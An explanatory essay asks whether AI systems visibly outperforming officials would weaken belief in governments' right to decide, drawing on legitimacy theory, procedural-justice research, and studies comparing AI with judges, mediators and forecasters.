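# Does Visibly Better AI Performance Erode the Legitimacy of Human Governments?

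## What legitimacy means, and how better machines might weaken it

A government is legitimate, in one sense, when it has the right to make decisions that bind the people who live under it. Social scientists mostly call a government legitimate when those people believe it has this right. The belief matters because officials cannot supervise everyone, so taxes, court rulings and planning decisions work only if most people comply voluntarily. The belief may rest partly on how well officials do their work, some of which AI systems now do too. If an AI system visibly does that work better, the belief might weaken.

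In a hypothetical benefits office, staff decide who qualifies for disability payments under rules that a parliament wrote. For a year, an AI system assesses the same claims alongside them, with no power to award payments. Auditors then check both sets of decisions against the full files. They find that the staff got 12% of claims wrong and the AI system 4%, and newspapers publish both figures.

Since the audit, the office's staff can no longer say that nobody is in a position to judge these claims better than they do. The statute still gives them the power to decide, claimants still apply there because nobody else will pay them, and the staff are no worse at the job than they were a year ago. Whether the office has lost legitimacy depends on what legitimacy is and what it rests on.

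### The right to decide and the belief in it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes authority as a right to issue commands and, possibly, to enforce them. A body has de facto authority if it claims this right and enough people acquiesce, but its authority is legitimate only if it actually holds the right. It has normative legitimacy if its claim meets a defensible moral standard, and perceived legitimacy if people believe it has the right to make binding decisions, whether or not they like a given decision. A body can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. An audit of error rates could change perceived legitimacy within a day, but it does not settle whether a body has normative legitimacy.

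Max Weber (1922) argued in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* that habit, personal advantage, affection and ideals are together too unreliable to sustain a system of command, so every such system also tries to cultivate a belief in its legitimacy. He identified three grounds for this belief: the legality of rules and of the offices they create, the sanctity of old traditions, and devotion to an exceptional person.

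The benefits office's authority rests on legality. A claimant who accepts a refusal is obeying the law, not the clerk, and the clerk has power only within the office's remit. Legal authority does not depend on the clerk's skill or on the office's continued success. The authority of an exceptional person, by contrast, tends to disappear if the leader keeps failing and the followers see no benefit. Weber's example is the Chinese emperor, who had to do public penance after floods or droughts and might even have to abdicate.

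Skill still matters to legal authority, because officials are appointed for technical qualifications certified by examinations or diplomas. Weber described bureaucratic administration as "the exercise of control on the basis of knowledge". He thought it more precise and reliable than any other form of administration, and the only alternative he saw for running a modern state was dilettantism. An AI system with a third of the staff's error rate is another alternative, so the audit damages the office's claim to know best but does not affect its legality. Most of the disagreement about AI and legitimacy is about how much the public's belief in the office's legitimacy depends on each, which is an empirical question.

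In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), David Beetham called Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". He complained that if legitimacy is only belief, social scientists end up studying how rulers persuade people, and the fall of the communist regimes in 1989 looks like a failure of public relations. On his account, power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, that beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify those rules, and that the ruled express consent through acts such as voting. For the rules to be justified, power must come from a rightful source, its holders must have qualities that suit them to it, and the arrangement must serve a general interest.

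The audit could therefore damage legitimacy without anyone changing their principles. Beetham argued that Britain's electoral system was losing legitimacy because parties' shares of seats had drifted away from their shares of votes, although the British believed in representation as much as ever. This weakness existed before anyone exploited it. His account of the European aristocracy is even closer to the case of the benefits office. Nobles justified their position by the superior qualities they claimed came with birth. As economies and states expanded, people of low birth filled new posts, and so many proved capable that they no longer seemed like exceptions. The public could keep believing that capable people should hold power and still conclude that the wrong people held it.

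The same kind of evidence seems able to weaken part of the claim to power of officials who hold their posts because they are competent. A noble's claim rested largely on superior quality, but a benefits officer also holds power under a law passed by an elected parliament, and Beetham regards "the people" as the most common source of legitimacy in contemporary societies. An AI system with better judgement would weaken the part of the officer's claim that rests on competence, but not the part that rests on that law.

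He also thought that asking people whether they consider a power legitimate is the wrong way to judge its legitimacy, since the law, the society's values and acts of consent can all be observed directly. Most research on AI and government does ask people, so its findings concern perceived legitimacy. His objection still matters when a poll shows no change, because a justification can fail some time before the public notices.

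### Obedience, satisfaction and trust

If a claimant does not contest the office's refusal, that obedience is poor evidence that they believe in its right to decide. Weber noted that people also submit out of self-interest, or because they are weak and have no acceptable alternative. The last reason matters here because a working AI system is an alternative. If claimants leave the office as soon as they can take their claims elsewhere, they may never have believed in its right to decide and may have obeyed only because they had no other choice.

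Satisfaction is liking what the office does. Trust is expecting its staff to act competently and honestly when nobody is checking. A claimant can lack both and still accept the office's legitimacy. She may believe that it was wrong to refuse her claim and that its next refusal will probably be wrong too, yet accept that the decision was the office's to make. Conversely, someone may trust a neighbour who is a doctor to judge a disability better than any clerk, without thinking the neighbour has the right to issue rulings. Trusting an AI system's answers is likewise different from granting it authority.

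The political scientist David Easton grouped these attitudes under the term political support. In *Theoretical Approaches to Political Support* (1976), he treated legitimacy as one dimension of support, alongside trust, loyalty and confidence. He is best known for distinguishing specific support from diffuse support. Specific support is approval of what the current office-holders do, and it rises and falls with events. Diffuse support is attachment to the institutions themselves. Easton likened it to a reservoir of goodwill that lets people stay loyal to a system through a period of bad government. But diffuse support can also decline. In *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975), written just after Watergate, he asked whether Americans were moving from distrust of particular presidents to distrust of all presidents, a shift that could be traumatic for a political system.

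Someone with low specific support for the benefits office might say "this minister has run the place badly", while someone with low diffuse support might say "this office should not be deciding claims at all". Ordinary failure tends to produce the first complaint, and elections offer a remedy by bringing in new people who may do better. But if an AI system outperforms this year's staff because it outperforms trained people in general, it will outperform their replacements too, and changing the minister will not help. This is the main reason to think AI might weaken diffuse support where an ordinary scandal would not.

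Specific and diffuse support are harder to tell apart in survey data than their definitions suggest. *The Underlying Structure of Political Support* (Menzner and Schweizer, 2026) used 29 waves of a German election panel, with 34,094 respondents between October 2016 and October 2024. Of its eight measures, satisfaction with the chancellor and with the government were the most specific, while opposition to dictatorship, opposition to rule by experts, and identification with Germany were the most diffuse. The specific measures swung more, but all eight fitted a single scale better than two separate ones, and a change in one measure usually predicted later changes in the others, in both directions. The most diffuse items fitted that scale only loosely, and respondents may hide undemocratic views, so a second attitude could still exist. If satisfaction with the benefits office and attachment fall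 together, the survey may partly be measuring one attitude twice.

### Input, throughput and output

Legitimacy can also come from different stages of a decision. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' influence on decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from how well those decisions solve citizens' problems. Vivien Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third type between them, throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether officials work competently and openly, answer for what they do, and listen to the people affected. Both scholars were writing about the European Union, and Schmidt offers the three types as normative standards, but they work equally well as a list of reasons people might have for believing a government is legitimate.

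The benefits office has all three kinds of legitimacy. Its input legitimacy comes from the voters, who elected the parliament that wrote the eligibility rules and can vote out a government that tightens them. Its throughput legitimacy comes from staff giving reasons for their decisions and treating like cases alike, and from claimants being able to appeal to someone who has to answer. Its output legitimacy comes from paying people who cannot work the right amount on time.

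The audit measured output. An AI system that applied the same statute would leave voters' influence about the same, at least as long as parliament kept writing the rules. It could improve or weaken throughput. It might treat similar cases more consistently than forty clerks do, but it might also give no reasons that a claimant could contest.

On Schmidt's account, good results can make up for thin participation, and wide participation can make up for mediocre results. Good process can't make up for either, but bad process (oppressive, incompetent, corrupt or biased) undermines public belief in legitimacy however good the results or wide the participation. Because incompetence counts as bad process, the audit could hurt the office in two ways. Twelve errors in a hundred are a poor result, and next to the AI system's four, they may also start to look like evidence that the staff are incompetent,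 although nobody thought so when twelve was the only figure available.

### The argument in five steps

The worry about AI and the legitimacy of governments can now be set out as an argument:

1. People's belief in a government's right to decide depends partly on the results it achieves.
2. AI systems visibly achieve better results than officials in parts of the work of governing.
3. People then judge officials against AI.
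4. When officials come off badly in that comparison, people believe less in their right to decide, and are not merely less satisfied with them.
5. That belief moves to the AI systems, or to whoever runs them.

If people never compare officials with AI, better AI performance cannot lower their belief in their government's legitimacy by this route. The final step can also fail even if the earlier ones hold, since a government may lose its people's belief without anyone else gaining it.

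Step 1 would be weakened if belief in a government's legitimacy stayed steady while results rose and fell. For example, services in a country might decline for a decade and voters might throw out one government after another, yet still treat each new government's decisions as binding. Swings in satisfaction would not rescue the step, since those are expected either way. The word "partly" makes the step hard to refute outright, so how much legitimacy depends on results matters more than whether it depends on them at all.

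Step 2 requires AI to be better and people to see that it is. It would fail if the advantage vanished on real caseloads, or if an AI system cut wrongful payments only by increasing wrongful refusals. It would also fail where people disagree about which decisions are correct, because then nobody can count the errors. An advantage known only to auditors would not change public opinion. Visibility matters most for perceived legitimacy, because the rest of the argument would hold equally well if people widely but falsely believed that AI governs better.

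Step 3 concerns the benchmark against which people judge an institution's performance. People might keep comparing the benefits office with its own past, or with the office in the next country. To test this, researchers can tell a random half of survey respondents the AI system's error rate and then ask everyone to rate the staff. If the two halves give the same ratings, respondents are not judging the staff against the AI system. They might also consider that comparison irrelevant, just as people don't think less of a judge because a calculator adds faster. Or they might credit the government for buying the system, in which case better AI would raise the government's standing.

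Testing step 4 takes at least two questions, one about satisfaction and one about the right to decide. It would be evidence against the step if people who hear about the audit rate the staff lower but are just as likely to say the office is entitled to rule on claims, and just as willing to accept a ruling against them. If scores on both questions fall, that supports the step, but less than it appears to, because Menzner and Schweizer found that such attitudes move closely together.

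People who lose faith in officials may turn to the courts, to referendums or to a strong leader, or give up on politics. They may also want AI to advise while officials keep deciding, which is known as hybrid decision-making. Any of these responses would be evidence against step 5. A shift in power alone would not support the step. Weber observed that the trained permanent official usually gets his way in the long run over the minister, who is nominally in charge but is not a specialist. Similarly, benefits staff could end up approving whatever the AI system recommends while claimants, voters and staff all still believe that the right to decide belongs to the office.

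## How far a government's legitimacy depends on its results

People tend to like a government that gives them what they want, but Step 1 is about whether results also affect their belief in the government's right to decide. Two lines of research on this question seem to contradict each other. One finds that fair treatment matters much more than winning, while the other finds that winning matters much more than who made the decision or how.

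### Fair treatment and winning

In *The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience*, the psychologist Tom Tyler studied what shaped traffic and misdemeanour defendants' attitudes towards judges and courts. Once he accounted for how fair the defendants thought their cases had been, the outcomes of those cases explained none of the remaining differences in their attitudes.

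Tyler (1988), in *What Is Procedural Justice*, looked at a wider range of encounters. He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 and analysed the 652 who had had more than superficial dealings with the police or courts in the previous year. They rated how good the outcome was for them, how it compared with their expectations, and how fair the outcome and the procedure were. Adding the fairness ratings to a statistical model that already contained the other ratings explained another 24% of the variation in people's reactions, on average. Adding the other ratings to a model that already contained fairness explained only about 1% more. For general support for the police and courts, which Tyler treated as diffuse support, the figures were 16% and 2%.

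The political scientist Peter Esaiasson doubted that this would carry over from police stops and court cases to policies that affect everyone at once. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) reports 27 experiments, mostly on high-school students. In 18 of them, participants read about a decision such as a ban on religious symbols in local schools. In the other nine, school classes received real money, about $290 on average, to give to charity or spend on a party. The researchers first asked participants which decision they preferred, then varied the procedure, for example by having citizens, elected representatives or expert officials decide. They compared people who got their preferred decision with people who did not.

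One of these experiments recruited adults waiting for buses and trains in Gothenburg. Their acceptance of a decision on religious symbols was 0.10 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when citizens made it by referendum than when expert officials made it. Getting the decision they preferred raised acceptance by 0.40. A later experiment asked 1,001 adults from a randomly recruited panel about a local ban on begging, then a controversial issue in Sweden. A referendum instead of a council decision raised acceptance by 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while getting the preferred decision raised it by 0.42. Across the experiments, it rarely mattered whether experts or elected representatives had decided.

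### Why the methods give different answers

Tyler's Chicago study compared people who felt fairly treated with people who did not, while the Swedish experiments changed the procedure itself. The difference matters because people who win tend to think the procedure was fair. In the begging experiment, getting the preferred decision raised perceived fairness by 0.26, about twice as much as holding a referendum did (0.12), and perceived fairness strongly predicted acceptance. A survey of the same people could therefore find that fairness mattered a great deal and winning added little, even though winning was a large part of why they thought the procedure was fair.

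Tyler got a similar result in his own experiments. For *Governing amid Diversity* (1994), he telephoned two samples of 502 adults around San Francisco and described a congressional committee to them. One sample heard about federal aid to hospitals that perform abortions, the other about job training for Black Americans. The committee was either balanced or one-sided, its hearings were open or closed, and its recommendation either matched the respondent's own view or did not. The committee's balance and openness both affected people's willingness to vote for a member of Congress who backed the decision. But agreement with the decision accounted for about five times as much of the variation as those two features together in the abortion experiment, and about twice as much in the job training experiment.

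The experiments mostly agree with each other, but the results differ by the kind of attitude measured. Tyler also asked the second sample about the real Congress, including whether they should accept decisions from Washington that they disagreed with, which is close to asking about perceived legitimacy. People felt more obliged to obey if they thought Congress was neutral (a standardised coefficient of 0.33, where 0 means no relationship), but hardly more if they thought its decisions favoured them (0.08). However, seeing its decisions as favourable predicted trust in Congress and respect for it (0.33) almost as well as seeing it as neutral did (0.40).

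This is probably the best evidence in these studies against a strong version of step 1. If the finding is right, results affect whether people trust and respect an institution much more than whether they feel bound by it. But it is only a correlation, and people may call Congress neutral because they already accept its authority. The Swedish experiments avoid this problem, but they measured willingness to accept one particular decision, not belief in the decision-maker's right to make it. Esaiasson and colleagues think that fair procedures could build trust in authorities over a longer period.

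Procedure did make a difference in one of their experiments, where the researchers interfered with some classes' votes by making the students vote again in favour of the losing option. Classes that voted without interference were more willing to accept the decision, by 0.14. Most of the other experiments compared procedures that a reasonable person might regard as fair, so it is less surprising that switching between them had little effect.

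Fair procedures might still cushion a government against bad results. Magalhães and Abril, in *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, describe research in which people seem to care less about outcomes the fairer the procedure is. Tyler's experiments on Congress do not support this idea, because disagreeing with the decision reduced the politician's votes by about as much when the committee was fair as when it was not.

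A bigger difficulty in applying these studies to AI is that by "results" they mean getting the decision one wanted, whereas the audit of the benefits office measured whether decisions were correct. An AI system that made fewer mistakes would not necessarily approve more claims, because it would prevent some wrongful payments as well as some wrongful refusals. People who would otherwise have been wrongly paid would be worse off because the system was more accurate.

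In Tyler's work, accuracy is part of what people mean by a fair procedure. In Chicago, people rated procedures as fairer if they thought the authorities had got the information they needed and had tried to bring the problem into the open. This mattered as much as having a say but less than the belief that officials had tried to be fair, and it mattered more among people who had gone to court than among those who had dealt with the police. The finding fits Schmidt's view that incompetence is a failure of process, and it suggests that the audit could make benefits staff look less fair even to claimants they paid.

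### When a whole government performs better or worse

Studies that compare countries come closer to measuring the kind of performance at issue here. In *Government effectiveness and support for democracy*, Magalhães (2014) used more than 100 surveys from nearly 80 countries and found that government effectiveness predicted public support for democracy better than any other national characteristic he examined. He argued that the many scholars who had treated diffuse support as immune to performance had read Easton incompletely.

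But effective governments differ from ineffective ones in many other ways. A country with a long history of stable institutions might have both competent officials and loyal citizens without either causing the other. Magalhães also defined effectiveness as how well governments formulate and implement policy, which is partly a matter of process.

He and Christopher Claassen later addressed both problems in *Effective Government and Evaluations of Democracy* (Claassen and Magalhães 2021). They followed 91 democracies from 1988 to 2018 and looked at what happened within each country when its results changed, measuring results by economic growth, healthcare quality and deaths from violence. They also distinguished satisfaction with the way democracy works in one's country from support for democracy over the alternatives, two attitudes that earlier research had often confused.

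Results affected satisfaction only slightly. When growth rose to five percentage points above a country's average, satisfaction increased slowly, peaking after 13 years at a tenth of a standard deviation above its starting level. Support for democracy did not detectably change. Better healthcare had no clear effect on either attitude. A fairly modest rise in killings, however, lowered satisfaction by 0.13 standard deviations after a little more than a decade. Support for democracy also fell, because dissatisfied people became slightly less attached to it.

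This makes step 1 look weak in democracies, at least for the kind of work in the benefits example. Assessing claims is more like running a health service than preventing murder. If thirty years of changes in healthcare did not affect support for democracy, processing disability claims better seems unlikely to.

Still, people can support democracy without accepting the authority of a particular office. Someone firmly committed to elections could also believe that benefits staff should no longer decide claims. Surveys about democracy would not detect this loss of acceptance, which is the change the audit seems most likely to cause.

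### Governments without competitive elections

Some governments' legitimacy depends more heavily on results. Performance legitimacy is the belief that rulers have the right to rule because they deliver security, growth or other benefits. China is the usual example, and the sociologist Zhao Dingxin is closely associated with the idea. Claassen and Magalhães cite his work among several studies in which effective government appears to strengthen support for autocratic regimes. Consistent with this, Magalhães found in some of his models that people in non-democracies supported democracy less where the government was more effective. They may have credited the system they lived under.

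Elections are one plausible reason for the difference. A voter who thinks the government is incompetent can help replace it and stay loyal to the system that let her do so. Chinese citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out of national office, so they find it harder to separate disappointment with the rulers from disappointment with the regime. Weber's Chinese emperor, who had to do penance after floods, was in a similar position.

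A government like this would have more to lose from an unfavourable comparison with AI. If it claims the right to rule because nobody else could run the country as well, evidence that a machine does part of the job better contradicts its main justification. An elected government can concede the point and still say that voters chose it. But an autocratic government usually has more control over whether anyone publishes the comparison. The cross-country studies did not test any of this, since they measured how well governments performed, not how they compared with a machine.

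### Influence as a means to results

Even in a democracy, elections might protect a government less than this suggests. If people value their influence mainly because it gets them better results, something else that delivered those results could replace it.

*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel 2026) describes a laboratory experiment that the legal scholar Christoph Engel ran with Luigi Mittone and others. Participants earned a fixed income by doing a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax. The tax went to one of ten charities, which the researchers had chosen so that most participants would like some but not all of them. By default, chance determined which charity received the money, but participants could pay part of their earnings to have a say instead.

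Participants' votes could allocate the money in three ways: all of it to the most popular charity, a split among the top three, or a share to every charity in proportion to its votes. Participants paid more for arrangements that gave them more personal influence, and were more honest about their taxes under those arrangements. So far this looks like strong support for input legitimacy.

But the researchers had also asked participants which charities they expected to be popular. Most correctly expected other people to choose charities they found acceptable themselves. Engel concluded that participants were buying influence to send the money where they wanted it to go, seeking input legitimacy "as a technology to achieve output legitimacy".

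On this reading, people would value the vote much less if a machine reliably sent the money to acceptable charities. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the only alternative to voting was a random draw, so nobody could choose between a vote and a good result without one. Someone who paid to avoid the draw may have wanted a better charity, a say in the choice, or both. A clean test would guarantee people their preferred charity without a vote and measure how much they would still pay to vote.

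Someone who values a vote only for its results could still have reasons to keep it, even if a machine governed well. The machine would need information about what people want, and voting is one way to provide it. People may also want to be able to correct the machine if it goes wrong later or if they change their minds.

The larger problem is that the participants mostly agreed with each other, whereas people in politics often want incompatible things. No machine can ban begging in a town for one resident and allow it for her neighbour, however well it predicts the effects of each policy. One of them will lose, and the government needs that person to accept the decision.

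### Accepting a decision one opposed

Losers' consent is the willingness of people who did not get the decision they wanted to accept it as legitimate. The Swedish experiments suggest that a government can do little to gain it by changing who decides. Listening to people and explaining decisions may help more. In a separate survey experiment and case study, Esaiasson and colleagues found that politicians gained more acceptance this way than by following majority opinion, although people on the losing side were reluctant to believe that politicians had been responsive.

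Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tried to improve losers' consent by showing people who was on the other side. They recruited 181 Americans online to vote on three proposals about work: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a preference for domestic applicants. About half the participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half of all participants saw a chart of the people who had given interviews, arranged by how likely each was to support the proposal. They had to open three profiles from across the range, each with an account of the person's experiences and recordings from the interview. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

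Participants who had seen the chart trusted the outcomes more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and felt they understood the decisions better, by 0.77. They were also somewhat more willing to comply, by 0.34, although that result was less certain (p = .06). Their support for the policies themselves did not measurably change, so they seem to have become more willing to accept decisions that went against them.

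Some of this improvement may have come from having any information at all. The other participants saw little more than the result and a brief statement that a majority had wanted it, and several described the process as opaque. The researchers could not tell whether the stories, the voices or the breakdown of opinion caused most of the improvement. The decisions were also simulated, so losing had no real consequences for participants.

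Giving people a chance to speak in an interview made them feel heard, but the chart raised trust among those interviewed by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees had invested more in the process and so reacted worse when it went against them.

AI systems, and not only human officials, can help earn losers' consent. An AI system conducted these interviews, selected the excerpts and predicted people's views. But it helped by showing people one another's reasons, not by making a better decision than they would have made. Someone on the losing side disagrees about which results are better, so better results do little to persuade her.

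### What better machines could cost a government

People could become less satisfied with the benefits office, less confident that it gets claims right and somewhat less convinced that it is fair. The office would also lose the support of anyone who had valued public control of it only as the best available way to get correct payments.

It is less clear whether the damage would spread to the political system. Easton thought that dissatisfaction would eventually shift from a government to the regime if results kept failing to improve. Claassen and Magalhães mostly studied ordinary changes, such as recessions that ended. If AI kept outperforming the government under every minister, that would be more like the persistent failure Easton had in mind, so their reassuring result may not apply. The case of violent crime also suggests that a government would risk more if machines outperformed it at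 keeping people safe than at assessing their claims.

But a machine's better results would not change the office's basis in law and elections or make the office less neutral. In Tyler's survey, a sense of obligation was associated with neutrality but not with favourable decisions. The office would be in a worse position if the audit had found that its staff wrongly refused one ethnic group twice as often as another and the AI system did not. Even if the overall error rates were still 12% and 4%, claimants would then have a reason to doubt the office's neutrality as well as its skill.

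## Where AI can be shown to outperform public officials

The audit of the benefits office was an easy comparison because a statute defined what counted as a correct decision. Real comparisons are rarely this easy, but step 2 needs some that come close. For step 2, an AI system is visibly better than officials if it does the same task, does better on a measure that people with different politics accept, and produces a result that the public can see and believe.

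Many impressive AI results do not show that AI outperforms public officials. A model that passes a law exam has not done a judge's job, and whether a model writes better speeches than a minister is a matter of opinion. The public can also overlook a real advantage for decades. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) cites research going back to 1954 in which statistical models predicted more accurately than people did. Few voters have heard of this research, so it has probably not changed what they think of judges or doctors.

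### Better on every count, or only on balance

Suppose a court decides whether to jail or release each of 1,000 defendants before trial, and researchers estimate what would have happened if either of two AI systems had decided instead.

| | Detained | Released | Reoffended after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | 300 | 700 | 70 |
| System A | 250 | 750 | 60 |
| System B | 200 | 800 | 90 |

Fewer people go to jail and fewer reoffend under System A than under the court, so someone who cares only about liberty and someone who cares only about crime would both choose it. System B would keep 100 more people out of jail than the court does, but 20 more would reoffend. Reasonable people will disagree about whether sparing five people jail is worth one extra reoffender.

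Suppose detaining one defendant is *w* times as bad as one defendant reoffending. The total harm is then *w* times the number detained, plus the number who reoffend, which is 300*w* + 70 for the court, 250*w* + 60 for System A and 200*w* + 90 for System B. System A does less harm than the court for any positive *w*. System B does less harm than the court only if *w* is above 0.2, and less than System A only if *w* is above 0.6. More data about defendants could make the counts more accurate, but it could not determine what *w* should be. Only System A is therefore better than the court by an agreed measure, and choosing System B is a political judgement about *w*.

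Even System A's advantage depends on what the researchers count. If its 60 reoffenders committed worse crimes than the court's 70, or if it detained more members of one ethnic group, some people would reasonably stop preferring it. The more things people care about, the harder it is for any system to be better on all of them.

The figure of 60 is also less certain than it looks, because System A would release at least 50 people whom the court kept in jail, and nobody knows what they would have done if released.

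### Bail decisions

The best-known real comparison ran into this difficulty. American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant should await trial in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on past cases to make this prediction, then simulated what would have happened if courts had followed it.

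*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that in simulation the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. Either result would be an improvement of System A's kind, and the model could have reduced racial disparities at the same time. For a city that jails about 50,000 people a year, *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) put the reduction in jailing at about 20,000 people.

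The research also suggests where judges went wrong. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the seriousness of the current charge and too little to the defendant's prior record. The researchers trained a second model only to imitate the judges, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges did. Such a model copies a judge's usual habits but leaves out whatever varies between cases for no good reason. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that judges were responding to noise as if it were useful information.

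But the researchers had outcomes only for defendants whom judges had released, which is known as the selective labels problem. They dealt with part of it by comparing lenient judges with strict ones who saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 800 of a similar 1,000. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 900 behaved, so they can have the model pick 100 of them to detain and compare the offences among the remaining 800 with those among the strict judge's 800. This comparison uses only observed outcomes, but it can only test a model that detains more people than a lenient judge does. To show that a model could safely release people whom every judge would jail, researchers have to guess how those people would have behaved.

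Later work still has to guess how detained defendants would have behaved if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes that when judges consistently detain a certain kind of defendant, model-builders should treat this as a sign that those defendants are risky. That may be a sensible way to build a tool, but it cannot show whether the judges were wrong. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling in the missing outcomes relies on assumptions that nobody can verify. A court could find out by releasing some of these defendants at random, but few people would allow it.

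A tool that courts use has done worse than the simulated one. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) examined the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score given to American judges. It compared the decisions of judges who saw the PSA's recommendations, the decisions of judges who did not, and the recommendations alone. When the PSA and the judges disagreed, the PSA tended to be harsher. According to *Man and machine*, the PSA also misclassified more defendants than judges working alone did, and wrongly flagged more people as likely to reoffend.

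The PSA is a simpler tool than the one Kleinberg and colleagues tested, so this does not refute their findings. The evaluation had missing outcomes too, since nobody knows how a defendant who had to post cash bail would have behaved if released on a signed promise. But public opinion probably depends more on the tools courts use than on simulations in an economics journal, and on this evidence the court could fairly claim to be doing better than its software.

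Judges may also know things that are missing from the data. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that people have particular reason to want an individual decision from a judge when an algorithm lacks morally relevant information. For example, a defendant might be the only person looking after a sick parent. It also describes British research in which simple decision trees accurately modelled judges' bail decisions using only a few facts about each case. So judges may use less of this extra information than the argument implies, and the evidence about noise suggests that they sometimes use it badly.

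I therefore think the bail research is good evidence that judges predict inconsistently, but weaker evidence that a machine would produce better results in a real court.

### When people's preferences are the measure

Some researchers have tested AI on questions of value by letting people vote on the results. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues had groups play an investment game for money. Each player received an endowment and chose how much of it to put into a public fund, which was then paid out to the players according to a redistribution rule. Each group played several 10-round games, with a different rule for each game.

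The researchers began with three rules based on familiar political principles. The strict egalitarian rule split the fund equally whatever people put in, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule paid players according to how much they contributed, and the liberal egalitarian rule according to the share of their starting amount they contributed. The researchers then trained an AI system to design a rule that people would vote for. Its rule reduced the initial inequality, penalised players who contributed little, and won a majority against the human-designed alternatives.

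People will accept a majority vote as a measure of performance only if they agree that the majority should decide. A player who lost money under the winning rule could accept the count and still call the rule unfair. The AI system's achievement was to draft a popular proposal. The players gave that proposal its authority by choosing it, which is input legitimacy in Scharpf's terms. A parliament that adopted such a rule would seem to be using AI to help draft policy rather than being outperformed by it.

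The game was also much simpler than tax policy. Players could see within 10 rounds what a rule did to them, whereas a real tax reform takes years to work and coincides with many other changes. Winning votes in the game does not show that an AI system could write a better tax code than a finance ministry.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested AI on a task closer to ordinary politics. Participants wrote their opinions on a social or political issue, and an AI mediator drafted a statement the group might endorse. The participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. In research involving 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after AI mediation, but not after simply sharing opinions.

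This is a fairly direct comparison on one task, judged by the people affected. But the AI system was compared with mediators, not elected representatives, and drafting a statement is only part of a representative's job. The groups also did not have to divide a budget or live with the result.

There is still little evidence from real politics. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay about the system, reports relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation, despite much speculation. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in deliberation. If people value meeting their opponents and working out a compromise with them, a better-written statement gives them only part of what they want.

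### Forecasting

Forecasting contests avoid both the missing outcomes in the bail research and the disputes about fairness. Everyone answers the same questions, the outcomes become known, and the organisers publish the scores. Governments also forecast things like tax revenue, benefit claims and the spread of disease.

AFP reported in October 2026 that AI entries had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI system had won it before. Metaculus's own bots had placed 37th, 23rd and 33rd in three earlier Cups, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, although specialised bots did better. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) recalled writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. By August 2026 he thought they were close. He works with an AI forecasting company,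 but the public leaderboard supported his view.

The result of one contest can depend on luck, and a separate Metaculus comparison was closer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring 2026.

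A statistical tie does not prove that the teams are equally good. Metaculus warned against that reading of the spring round, in which the bots trailed by 1.25 points. The professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but when the bots won, they often won by larger margins.

There is also some dispute about what a good score means. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's own benchmark. *The copier line* objects that forecasters see the current market price before they answer the benchmark's market questions. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. Matching a superforecaster on these questions may therefore take little more than copying the market.

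The contests suggest that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people, which probably makes them better than most officials whose jobs include forecasting. But neither Metaculus result compares AI with a government department. A finance ministry could easily make that comparison by publishing its revenue forecasts next to an AI system's and checking both against actual revenue a year later. If the AI system were consistently more accurate, this would be an unusually clear case of visible superiority.

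It would still cover only part of the ministry's work, because supporters and opponents of a benefit cut could accept the same forecast of its effects and continue to disagree about whether to make the cut.

### Work without an answer key

Much of a civil servant's work, unlike a forecasting contest, involves working out why a programme is failing, deciding what evidence would help, and proposing something better. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks like these and on tasks where success is easy to verify.

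In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 in model credits. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, and they responded to criticism of the design by adding caveats instead of changing it. They also rarely abandoned an approach that was not working, which is a familiar weakness of government programmes too.

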